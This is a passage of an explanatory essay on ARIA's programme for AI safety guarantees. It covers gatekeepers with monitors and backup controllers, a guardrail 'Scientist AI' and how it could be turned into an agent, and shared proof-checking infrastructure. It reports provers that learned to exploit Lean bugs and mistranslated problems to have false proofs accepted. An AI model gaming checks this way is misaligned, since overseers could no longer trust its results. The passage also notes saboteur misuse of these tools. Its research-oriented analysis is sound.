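Without outside heat, the total therefore falls toward zero, so it is a Lyapunov function for the battery and cabinet together. The connection uses half of the battery's cooling rate. Capucci and Myers call this allowance "slack", and the joined system needs some cooling left over after all its connections are counted. If the cabinet also heated the battery, two parts that are stable separately could form an unstable whole, and the check would fail.

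A further rule lets an engineer certify a coarse model and carry the certificate over to a detailed one, provided the detailed model maps onto the coarse one in a way that respects how both change. This could save a great deal of computation. But Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work, along with an extension to supermartingales, which the gatekeeper would need for limits on probability.

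### Backup controllers

The gatekeeper has a monitor and a backup controller in case the world model is wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that switching the AI off may be dangerous, for instance when it is driving a car. The backup controller is therefore meant to bring the system to a safe state.

ARIA wanted the backup to have stronger guarantees in a wider variety of situations, in exchange for worse performance. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example, the backup has a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The full specification might cover traffic law and comfort, while the backup only has to stop the car without hitting anything.

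The monitor also has to hand over control while the system is still in a state that the backup controller's certificate covers. Suppose a battery's backup controller stops charging and runs a fan, and its certificate covers temperatures up to 50°C. If the temperature can rise by two degrees between measurements, the monitor has to hand over at 48°C. If it waited for a reading of 50°C, the battery could already be hotter than the certificate covers.

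This arrangement may be the most attractive part of the method for an agent developer. If the backup can always take over in time, the main policy doesn't need a certificate and can be any neural network, however opaque. The developer has to certify only a simple backup controller and the rule for switching to it, and still gets the full performance of its best policy when the backup isn't needed.

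The arrangement works only where the system can reach a safe state. A battery can do so by stopping charging, but an agent can't take back a confidential email it has sent. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next one, which shortens the time each proof has to cover.

### The same loop with a different specification

The loop produces an agent, as ARIA intended. Its April 2025 call describes the programme as an effort to build a "general-purpose AI workflow for producing domain-specific AI agents" and decision-support tools. ARIA hoped that the certified controllers would beat uncertified ones, such as language models acting in a loop, on performance as well as robustness. The nine-rooms algorithm also does some planning, because it compares routes and keeps the one with the highest guaranteed chance of success. Dalrymple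 and colleagues note that an automated planner can verify its own work by producing plans that both reach a goal and satisfy a safety specification.

The learner receives a target region and an unsafe region, and its calculations don't depend on why someone chose them. A saboteur could set a burning battery as the target and any state that sets off an alarm as the unsafe region. Dalrymple acknowledged this kind of risk in his 2024 thesis. The April 2025 call warned more bluntly that the planned machine-learning capabilities "would come with substantial misuse risks" in the wrong hands.

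The certificate probably adds little to that risk. Most attackers don't need proof that a plan will work, because they can try another if it fails. Proof would be more useful to an attacker with only one chance, or to an army that has to convince its own commanders that an autonomous weapon will do as they specified. A saboteur gains more from the trained policy and the world model than from the certificate, and ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy without one.

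### Why a guarantee needs a better model than an agent does

A single omission from a roughly correct model can make a guarantee false even if the agent still performs well, as the overheated battery shows. Suppose the model leaves out dust on the fan, and the true probability of a one-degree rise each minute is 0.4 instead of 1/3. The chance of overheating is then 4.2%, more than five times the certified limit of 0.78%, so the guarantee is false. Yet the controller still cools the battery safely in almost 96% of cases, compared with just over 99% before, and the owner might not notice the difference.

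Engineers who suspect dust on the fan can certify the controller for every probability from 1/3 to 0.4. The function V = 1.5^(k−3) works for the whole range, but the upper bound on the risk rises to 5.9%. If the specification requires a risk of at most 1%, the gatekeeper will reject the controller, even though it meets that requirement when the fan is clean.

Small errors also build up over time. A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a formula for a proof that covers n steps. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the real system meets the specification with probability at least:

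(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model of an electricity market is wrong in one hour out of every thousand, the formula guarantees safety for a whole year (8,760 hours) with a probability of only about one in 6,400. A 99% guarantee for the year would require a model that is wrong in no more than about one hour per century. The formula is pessimistic because most errors do no harm, but a proof must account for the possibility that any given error does.

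The same errors would do little harm to a trading agent. If each wrong hour cost it the profit of ten good ones, it would still keep about 99% of its annual profit. It would do worse if its planner chose plans that depended on the model's errors, as planners tend to do, but a trader can monitor its losses and correct the model. So a world model can be useful to agents for years before it is good enough for the gatekeeper.

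### Dickson's objections and the replies

The gatekeeper therefore depends heavily on how accurate world models can become. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that they won't be accurate enough for the most important AI threats in the near future. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and symbols can describe the physical world only approximately. Dickson also argued that proofs that a drone won't crash would be extremely valuable, so some should already exist if they were remotely practical.

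Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out failures caused by bugs in the onboard software. The proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single very simple cell covered 20 minutes of the cell's life, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the particular body. Researchers at Google had mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI,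 Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly said that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Dickson's objection applies fully to one example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a system that verifies whether the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence stays below a set limit. Its world model would be "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". The paper also includes a more modest proposal, for machines that provably can't synthesise certain known pathogens. That requires a list of forbidden sequences and a way to recognise them, not a simulated body. One commenter on Dickson's essay treated this as the actual proposal for biology and replied that the essay attacked claims nobody had made, which is only half right given the paper's other example.

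Steve Omohundro, a co-author of that paper, replied to Dickson that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable and don't have to verify existing ones. He wanted to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, for example by proving that a device won't leak its cryptographic keys. He added that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026. AI has since passed that level, which should make certificates much easier to find, but better proofs still can't detect physical problems such as a dusty fan.

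Another participant in the same discussion accepted the goal for a program's own behaviour but doubted it for effects on other systems. A programmer can prove that a piece of code never runs two motors in opposite directions. To prove that the code will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, the programmer would also need a description of that server, including its bugs. A gatekeeper for a general-purpose agent on the internet would face this problem constantly, far more than a gatekeeper for a battery would.

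Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They replied that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but keeps it accurate. They also argued that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Finally, they argued that if AI systems can become powerful enough to carry out complicated plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

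The last argument is the weakest, because an AI system could be dangerous with a model that is much too rough to certify anything. A dangerous agent has to find only one plan that works, and it can often adjust the plan along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong.

The history of bridge building gives the advocates better support. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a figure that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. The failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory better, although they never had a perfect model of a bridge. Dickson would correctly call their calculations estimates, not guarantees, but a gatekeeper that reduced accidents as much would still be worth having. In practice, the disagreement is about how often a model leaves out something important and whether the monitor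 detects the problem in time.

If Dickson is right, the problem is worse for the gatekeeper than for the other uses, because a policy trained on an approximate model can still work well and a scientist can still learn from the model.

### Why few agent builders would choose this method

Certificates are nevertheless a poor tool for building most agents. The loop begins with a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and a developer who doesn't need a guarantee can stop there. In the 2023 experiment, continuing took up to four hours for each short trip across a floor, and the resulting guarantee was far below what the agent seems to achieve. Žikelić and colleagues also state that their algorithm may fail to return any policy and that its probability bounds aren't tight.

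The method also requires the developer to supply the rule by which the system changes, the distribution of the random disturbances, and a limit on how sharply the system can respond to a small change in state or action. All of this is available for a battery. A coding agent's state includes thousands of files, and changing one character in them can break the whole program, so a grid of nearby states has no useful meaning. The most commercially important agents, language models that write software or negotiate by email, are the least like anything in these experiments.

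The specifications are also narrow. In the nine rooms, the task language lets a developer combine instructions such as "reach this room and avoid that wall", in sequence or as alternatives. Dalrymple and colleagues deliberately exclude open-ended goals, such as earning as much money as possible. A system must be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that further optimisation gains nothing. This requirement is inconvenient for an investor who wants the highest possible return.

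These drawbacks would shrink if verification became cheap. Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the beginning, and each new AI system to cost much less to verify once good specifications and methods exist. Regulators could also require guarantees for robots, aircraft or power stations, and companies could then sell only certified agents. For general-purpose agents, however, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "uncompetitive" to develop verified software instead of generally capable AI.

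### A predictor without goals

Some researchers would rather not train a policy at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Asked about the battery, it might weigh a theory in which the fan is clean against one in which it is dusty, and put the chance of overheating at 2%.

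As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is above a set limit. It would be a gatekeeper that relies on an estimate instead of a certificate. The Scientist AI's training has a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. ARIA's April 2025 call allowed methods of this kind as well as proofs.

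They offer less assurance than a supermartingale. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10 and place convergence of this sort at level 6. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can also quantify how much remains uncovered after a finite time. However, a predictor can consider theories that nobody wrote down in advance, which a fixed world model can't.

Bengio and colleagues take the danger of accidental agency seriously. A system that predicts elections could start to influence them, since people react to published forecasts. The researchers therefore want to keep the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world. They also suggest asking for predictions about an imaginary world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it can't make its own forecasts come true.

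They expect the predictor to work alongside agents as a guardrail, however, and they want to use it to help build even smarter AI, including superintelligent AI, because they consider that task particularly dangerous to give to agentic systems. They also explain that its predictions can be used to design experiments, so scientific discovery would not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. Choosing an experiment by predicting what it will reveal is already a form of planning, although a person can still decide whether to carry it out.

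Turning the predictor into an agent would take very little extra code. The guardrail already estimates the probability of harm after each proposed action. A programmer could estimate the probability of profit instead, carry out the action with the highest probability, and repeat. The safeguards against accidental agency apply to the predictor's training and to how it answers questions, but this loop would run outside the predictor. Someone who could query a Scientist AI freely could therefore use it to power an agent that pursues their goals, even if the Scientist AI has no goals of its own.

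## Shared storage and proof checking as infrastructure for AI agents

Each experiment with certificates involved one world model, one policy and a few hours of computing. A national grid would need thousands of linked models. People and AI agents would keep revising them, so a certificate for last month's model might not apply to the current one. ARIA is therefore also funding software that stores models, specifications and proofs together and rechecks them when something changes.

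### What the software should do

ARIA's February 2025 call asked for a version-control system for world models and specifications. Programmers already use version control, mostly Git, to keep old versions of their code and combine changes that several people made separately. Git compares files line by line, ignoring what the lines mean, so it can combine two edits without finding a conflict and still produce a program that doesn't work.

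Ammann wants to redesign this kind of software around AI agents, which may soon write proofs far larger than any people have written. She plans to store programs, models and proofs as structured objects instead of text. An agent could then retrieve every proof that depends on a battery's capacity without searching files for the word "capacity". Agents could also create branches, which are separate versions for trying something out, and merge them later. The store would keep abandoned branches so that others can see what failed.

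Ordinary databases reject certain entries, such as an order from a customer who doesn't exist. Ammann would also require a mathematical proof for some changes to the store, so that every theorem in it is true, provided the proof checker and its axioms are sound. Adding a fact shouldn't require rechecking everything, and many checks should run at once, perhaps on the same machines as the language model that writes the proofs. Each agent would work on its own local copy, and the copies would sync in the background, so a thousand agents wouldn't have to queue for one server.

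### One change from proposal to merge

In an invented example, a battery holds up to ten units of energy, and the specification requires at least two units to remain at all times. The current controller sells one unit in any hour that starts with more than two. An AI agent's job is to make the battery more profitable.

1. The agent makes a branch on its local copy and changes the rule, so that the controller sells two units in any hour that starts with more than two.
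2. It submits the new rule with an attempted proof. The software rejects the proof and returns a counterexample: an hour that starts with three units ends with one.
3. The agent changes the rule again, to sell two units only when the hour starts with more than three. The lowest such level is four, which leaves two, so the proof succeeds. The store accepts the change and rechecks only the proofs that depend on the selling rule.
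4. Meanwhile, another agent has used its own copy to let a clinic draw one unit in any hour that starts with more than three. Under the old selling rule this is safe, because an hour that starts with four units still ends with two.
5. The agents try to merge their branches. They edited different objects, so Git would probably combine the changes without a warning. But an hour that starts with four units would now lose three and end with one. The store refuses the merge and reports which requirement failed.
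6. The selling agent raises its threshold to more than four units and proves the combined version safe. An hour that starts with five units now ends with two, and the merge goes through.

Each of the two changes was safe in its agent's local copy. Local copies therefore reduce waiting but risk wasted work, since an agent can build on a change for hours before learning that it conflicts with someone else's. Ammann's list contains goals for the software but no measurements, so it is too early to say how often a thousand agents would lose work this way.

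Real checks won't always produce a counterexample when a proof fails. For a random system with a neural controller, a rejection may mean only that the agent hasn't found a good enough argument, and the controller could still be safe.

### Which features only a gate needs

A few items in the 2025 call make sense mainly for a gatekeeper, and agents writing a payroll system would not need them. The software should let AI agents verify probabilistic claims about a particular saved version of a neural controller, and it should accept neural barrier certificates. It might also have to package a controller and its backup as a finished program, with high assurance that the program computes exactly the verified function.

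The rest is much more general. Structured storage, branches and local copies would help any large group of agents that share a complicated object, such as a jet engine or a tax code. Speed is arguably more important for such a group than for the gate itself, since checking a new grid controller could take all night before it is allowed to run. But the search for a certificate does require quick checks, because an AI model may try thousands of candidates.

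Requiring proofs is useful wherever people can state exactly what must stay true. That covers compilers, cryptography and mathematics, but not much of biology. A laboratory testing whether a drug works can store its hypotheses in branches, but no proof checker can accept or reject them.

ARIA seems to have noticed how general this infrastructure is. In 2025, it told applicants it would not fund scaffolds for language-model agents or "software development in general". ARIA's *Funded projects* now describes the programme's aim as a world in which "fleets of AI agents" model and verify critical systems. The purpose is still verification, but software that coordinates fleets of agents is much closer to what ARIA had ruled out.

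Frontier laboratories can already build similar infrastructure for AI agents without ARIA. In August 2026, Anthropic set its model Claude to work on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The work ran on a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a shared tree showing how the theorems depended on each other. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems, all of which were rechecked.

Anthropic therefore has little need to use ARIA's store for pure mathematics. A free store would be more useful to university groups, small companies, and anyone whose proofs concern random physical systems, which ordinary proof assistants handle less conveniently.

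### The toolkit as a source of training tasks

Developers can also use a proof checker to train agents. In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA's interviewer that frontier laboratories could use the toolkit "to advance formal reasoning capabilities", and suggested verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol as training tasks. ARIA originally planned to judge the infrastructure partly by how well it connected to the training loops of its own machine-learning teams. It has since dropped that area, so outside laboratories are now the obvious users of such a connection.

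Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a test suite. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, including tricks. If the reward for a sorting program depends on 20 test lists, a program that merely stores the 20 answers gets full marks. That program could not be proved correct, because a proof would have to show that, for every possible list, the output is in order and contains the same items as the input.

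*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes how researchers treat proving as a kind of game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is a tactic (a command such as "split this into two cases"), and the game ends when nothing remains. Other systems write the whole proof at once. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), the model submits its proof to Lean, a widely used proof assistant, and whether the proof succeeds helps determine the model's reward. Nobody has to grade proofs by hand, so a model can practise on millions of problems.

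### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, and the company published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. The main obstacle was a shortage of formal problems, since few people write mathematics in Lean. Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, using the learning algorithm from AlphaZero, the company's chess and Go program, and trained on each verified proof.

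Many translation errors did little harm because AlphaProof could also disprove statements. If Gemini dropped a condition and made a true theorem false, the false statement was still a valid exercise.

For the 2024 olympiad, people translated the six problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants solved, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of each problem and trained on them until it could solve the original.

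### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes a system whose details are easier to follow, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model openly. The researchers first prompted DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, to sketch a proof in ordinary language and in Lean, leaving gaps for the difficult steps. They then used a much smaller model to try to fill each gap. When it filled them all, they joined the pieces into a full proof and attached the original reasoning. This produced a few hundred hard problems, each with an explanation and a verified proof.

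Reinforcement learning came next. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, which makes 8,192 attempts. A proof earned 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. The training method compares attempts at the same problem with one another. In its standard form, it gives attempt i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is the reward. If four of the 32 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each success then scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training pushes the model towards the successful proofs. If all 32 fail, there is no difference to learn from. Ren and colleagues therefore chose problems that were hard but that the model could already solve sometimes.

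The same constraint would apply to ARIA's toolkit. A complete firewall would be a poor first task because every attempt would fail. But a store of intermediate theorems and abandoned branches would contain many smaller tasks of graded difficulty, roughly what DeepSeek had to create for itself.

The finished model proved 61.9% of the 244 test problems in MiniF2F, a set of school and olympiad mathematics, with one attempt at each, and 88.9% with up to 8,192 attempts. It did much worse on PutnamBench, where it solved 49 of 658 problems taken from a hard undergraduate competition.

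### Provers that exploit the software around the kernel

DeepSeek's model had also learned to exploit a bug in Lean. Rute (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a May 2025 post on the Lean community's forum, that at least three of the model's proofs relied on the bug. The proofs used a command that searches for a suitable next step and leaves a placeholder in the meantime. When the command was combined with a certain change of type, that version of Lean didn't report a missing step and never passed the theorem to its kernel, the small core that checks proofs. The proofs counted as successes because Lean gave no error message.

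Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues noted that their smaller model had solved 13 Putnam problems that the larger one couldn't, often by using facts about the sizes of sets. Rute pointed out that using these facts was a way to trigger the bug. At least two of the smaller model's Putnam solutions were false, and the pattern cast doubt on others. The bug probably changed the main MiniF2F score by only one problem.

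Dalrymple's claim was about a "trusted kernel", which worked correctly here. But the rewards in a training loop depend on the output of the whole checking program, which is much larger than the kernel. Another member of the forum said that any model trained this way will use a loophole if it finds one, and advised laboratories to build the strictest possible checks into training from the start.

Two more Lean bugs came to light in 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that Lean's logical definition of a text function disagreed with the compiled code for it. When asked for one character at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text and the code gave the whole text. Lean has an option that lets a proof rely on compiled code, and using it turned the disagreement into a contradiction, from which any statement can be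 proved. A standard command that lists a proof's assumptions would have revealed that the proof relied on compiled code. 0dev's *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug* describes a worse case, in which the kernel itself accepted a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed both problems quickly.

Proof checkers are still much harder to cheat than test suites, but the checkers ARIA plans would be harder to secure than Lean's. Its 2025 call lists six kinds of proof or certificate that the software should handle, with room for new ones, and each needs a checker without loopholes. Ammann also wants checking to be fast and parallel, which usually requires trusting more code. Agents could use a fast checker while they search, with a slower, independent one checking everything before the store accepts it. A false proof in training wastes computing and teaches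 a bad habit, but the independent check matters more at the deployment gate, where a false proof would put an unsafe controller on the grid.

### Proving and software verification in late 2026

According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, the company's system had solved 637 of 672 PutnamBench problems by 22 December 2025, eight months after DeepSeek solved 49. Each solution cost $54 on average and took about five hours. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 13 million lines of Lean.

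AI agents have since begun to prove properties of software too. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Anthropic's coding agent was new, found the agent surprisingly good at individual proof steps but in need of a human "project manager". In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026).

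*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Claude wrote 900 times as many lines in a few weeks. The comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 proof covers what the system does, whereas Claude proved mainly that programs don't crash. Even so, work that only a few specialists could once do has become fairly routine for a company with enough computing power.

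Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests software libraries by running them on random inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned these tests into statements about every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked them. Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. An attacker could run the same process and keep the bugs secret instead of patching them, so this use of proof can aid attacks even when every specification is harmless.

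Other companies are selling similar work. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how an agent from the company Harmonic repaired a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version gave the same results. Speeding up code without changing what it does is ordinary commercial engineering, and a proof checker helps with it as much as with any safety project.

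### Whether the skill carries over

Better proving is a gain in AI capability, but the published results for these two systems don't settle whether training on proofs also makes a model better at planning, ordinary programming or science. Google DeepMind reported AlphaProof's performance on olympiad mathematics. Ren and colleagues tested their prover only on formal proofs, including in a comparison with DeepSeek-V3 on 15 competition problems. DeepSeek-V3 found eight answers by ordinary reasoning, while the prover was given the answers and proved six of them. Because these are different tasks, the comparison doesn't show whether the prover's training had improved its ordinary reasoning.

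There is evidence that provers can apply what they learn in one part of mathematics to another. DeepSeek's prover trained mostly on school-level problems, yet it proved 37.1% of a set of undergraduate textbook exercises. It also solved 12 of the 77 combinatorics problems that the researchers could test, although its training had concentrated on algebra and number theory.

The clearest influence is that of general reasoning on formal proof. DeepSeek's large model solved 49 Putnam problems when it reasoned in ordinary language before writing a proof, and 16 without that reasoning, given the same number of attempts. A general-purpose model also produced the sketches that started the process. This fits Dalrymple's reason for cancelling the machine-learning area, which was that general progress would deliver most of the formal skills anyway.

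Training a model on checked proofs could plausibly improve its other skills, especially programming, since a model that has to prove its code correct gets practice at noticing unusual cases. Researchers could measure this effect by training two copies of a model with equal computing power, one on checked proofs and the other on ordinary coding tasks, and comparing them on work that involves no proofs. Until somebody publishes such a result, there isn't enough evidence to say confidently whether ARIA's toolkit would speed up AI in general.

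### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker can't verify that a statement means what its author intended. Rute and Zhu (2025) discussed a MiniF2F problem with an incorrect Lean translation. DeepSeek's prover "solved" it by deriving a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. Zhu suspected that the model had learned during training to recognise and exploit such errors. DeepSeek's own test problems also included false statements and some with contradictory assumptions.

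Researchers have begun to audit formal proofs for problems that a single score would not distinguish. *ProofGate* checks separately whether a proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and whether the statement's assumptions can ever hold. Its tests include inspecting the axioms behind each proof and looking for counterexamples to the statement.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a task in which GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and the result to have no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the result to include every shared element. Similarly, a battery controller that never charges would satisfy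 a specification that mentions only overheating.

Software can catch some of these mistakes. Lahiri describes a test that takes a correct example, such as [2, 3] for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and alters the answer. A good specification accepts the original and rejects the altered version. The faulty specification fails this test because it accepts the empty list. But someone has to supply the correct examples, and Lahiri concludes that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. Asking users about concrete cases instead of formulas helps. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they first approved or rejected a few example results.

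Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that formalising a research paper took one to two times as long as writing it, rather than the usual ten times. Most of the human work went into the definitions and statements, which needed dozens of rounds of careful review.

How much review a proof needs depends on what it proves. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a mathematician can spend a minute checking the final statement and the few definitions it uses, and ignore the 13 million lines supporting it. Anthropic's work on software was also easy to specify, because everyone agrees that a library should not crash. Even so, the guarantee assumes a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of Linux, and it covers only 239 entry points to the libraries.

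Verified products can have gaps outside such boundaries. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, described known limitations and newly discovered gaps in the verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Category Labs, which is verifying a blockchain, found that a proof about a design can miss errors when the code departs from it. Ammann raises a related problem for proofs that pass between organisations, because a regulator needs good reason to believe that a company's proof concerns the product on sale and not another version.

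Ammann wants the toolkit's interfaces to show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A small team could then supervise a much larger fleet of agents. Reviewers will have more work with a power grid than with a software library, because "harm" is far harder to define than "crash" and they also have to check the world model.

Good specifications are therefore probably the most valuable thing ARIA could offer a frontier laboratory. Laboratories already have Lean, Rocq and enough computing power to run them, but they have few examples of realistic power grids or supply chains whose requirements experts have stated correctly. A model trained on faulty specifications would learn to exploit the mistakes.

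No laboratory is publicly known to train on ARIA's tools. Neither Ammann's thesis nor ARIA's list of projects mentions one, and the toolkit is still unfinished. So far, ideas have mostly passed from laboratories to ARIA. Ammann's reading list includes the papers on AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and ARIA plans for the checker to support Lean. But laboratories rarely publish what they train on and wouldn't need ARIA's permission to use open-source software, so outsiders might not find out if one started.

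## Who may use the tools, and whether open release is wise

Anyone can use open-source software without asking permission, including frontier laboratories, hospitals and armies. ARIA chose to make the toolkit open source in 2024, but it chose nearly the opposite arrangement for the AI it planned to develop alongside the toolkit.

### What ARIA planned to publish and what it planned to guard

In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple set a separate rule for each area. Toolkit teams would work in public by default and release their code under permissive licences, which let anyone use, change or sell it. They could take out patents only if they promised not to use them against others. He wanted to speed up adoption, and he hoped the toolkit would eventually support a worldwide system in which countries and companies check certificates from one another's AI systems. That system would be more complicated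 if different parties held private rights to parts of the toolkit.

The machine-learning team would work in a secure environment, under strict confidentiality agreements and rules about devices. Dalrymple wanted to keep model weights, and even most of the concrete ideas for algorithms, from leaking, because success would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as make accidents less likely. Unlike publication, secrecy can be reversed later.

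The two rules probably differed because the ability to find a plan and prove that it worked was scarce. In 2024, a saboteur with only the toolkit would have had a language for stating a harmful goal and a program for checking proofs, but no AI that could do this.

| Work | Rule in 2024 | Rule since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit | Public by default, with permissive licences | Open-source or permissively licensed by default |
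| Machine learning | Secure site, with a review before any release | None, because ARIA cancelled the area |
| Applications | Private property of the teams | Teams may keep parts private, but cybersecurity teams must publish specifications and proofs |

### The conditions on the £18m award

ARIA described the planned machine-learning capabilities as having a "potential dual-use nature" in its April 2025 call. It offered up to five teams a share of £1m to spend three and a half months designing an organisation that could be trusted with them. The full competition opened that June, and ARIA set these conditions for the winner:

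- It had to be a non-profit based in the UK. Companies and universities couldn't host the work directly, because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. They could set up an affiliated non-profit, but only with a separate board and legal structure.
- The board's sole mission had to be ensuring that decisions about the technology served humanity at large.
- Its cybersecurity had to be world-class.
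- At least £3.6m had to come from other funders.

The organisation also needed a process for reviewing every release, including papers, model weights and commercial licences. Even releases to the programme's own application teams needed review. ARIA planned for its sociotechnical researchers to look for ways the process could fail.

Applicants had up to 40 pages for questions about the organisation and up to ten for the technical plan. ARIA asked applicants how they would stop a later restructuring from separating the inventions from the original mission, and how they would pay for computing without compromising their governance. The second question was hard because the organisation would depend on outside money from the start. ARIA admitted that it didn't know what the best structure would be and said it might fund nobody.

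### Why ARIA cancelled the award

It funded nobody, though for a different reason. Dalrymple told ARIA's interviewer that he had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would win. He saw much less value in a dedicated team than before, because he expected many of the capabilities "to come online soon by default". When he mentioned this to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer asked why they didn't just stop, and they decided to do so.

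Dalrymple's explanation didn't depend on the work being too dangerous, or on the danger having passed. But if general-purpose models were about to learn to write world models and find certificates anyway, attackers would soon have those skills too, and keeping ARIA's version secret would have protected very little.

ARIA came close to saying so in early 2026, when it dropped the second round of physical applications. It had wanted those projects to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA wrote that progress since then had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". It didn't name any models, or say whether "openly available" meant free to download or on sale to the public. Either way, the secrecy planned in 2024 made sense only while the dangerous ability was rare.

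The same reasoning is harder to apply to the toolkit. ARIA says its programmes pursue capabilities that are "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". If that is true of the toolkit, ARIA bears some responsibility for the harm people do with it as well as the good. If it is false, releasing the toolkit does little harm, but funding it also achieves little. The case for open release depends mainly on whether the toolkit helps defenders more than attackers, because otherwise ARIA can't claim that it matters a great deal for safety and not at all for misuse.

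### Why a shared checker has to be open

Suppose two countries agree that neither will let an AI system run its power grid without a certificate showing that the risk of a blackout is below a set limit. Each will want to check the other's certificates on its own computers. Each will also want to read the checker's code, because a rigged checker could accept false certificates. A regulator that receives a certificate from a company will want to do the same.

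This is a strong argument for publishing the languages and the proof checker, but a weaker one for publishing everything people make with them, because a detailed model of a real grid would show a saboteur which lines matter most. Ammann points to zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, although she says adapting them to this job needs more work. Another drawback is that a foreign inspector who can't see the grid model can't tell if it leaves something out.

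The treaty has become a less important reason for openness. Dalrymple had calculated, in a simplified model, that rival powers could rationally agree not to use superhuman AI without safety guarantees if the safe route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. Ammann now thinks a timely agreement is less likely, so she relies more on people adopting the tools. She expects others to build the most important applications after the programme has ended, which they can do only if they are allowed to use the tools.

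### HACMS and the evidence for defence

The best evidence that wider use of proofs would make society more resilient comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how it tested proofs against professional attackers. Kathleen Fisher led HACMS and is now ARIA's chief executive, so she has an interest in the reputation of HACMS, but the attackers had most of the advantages in the tests.

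The attackers, known as the red team, had all the source code and design documents but no physical access to the vehicles. In the first six weeks they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle, including a small quadcopter that they could take over in flight.

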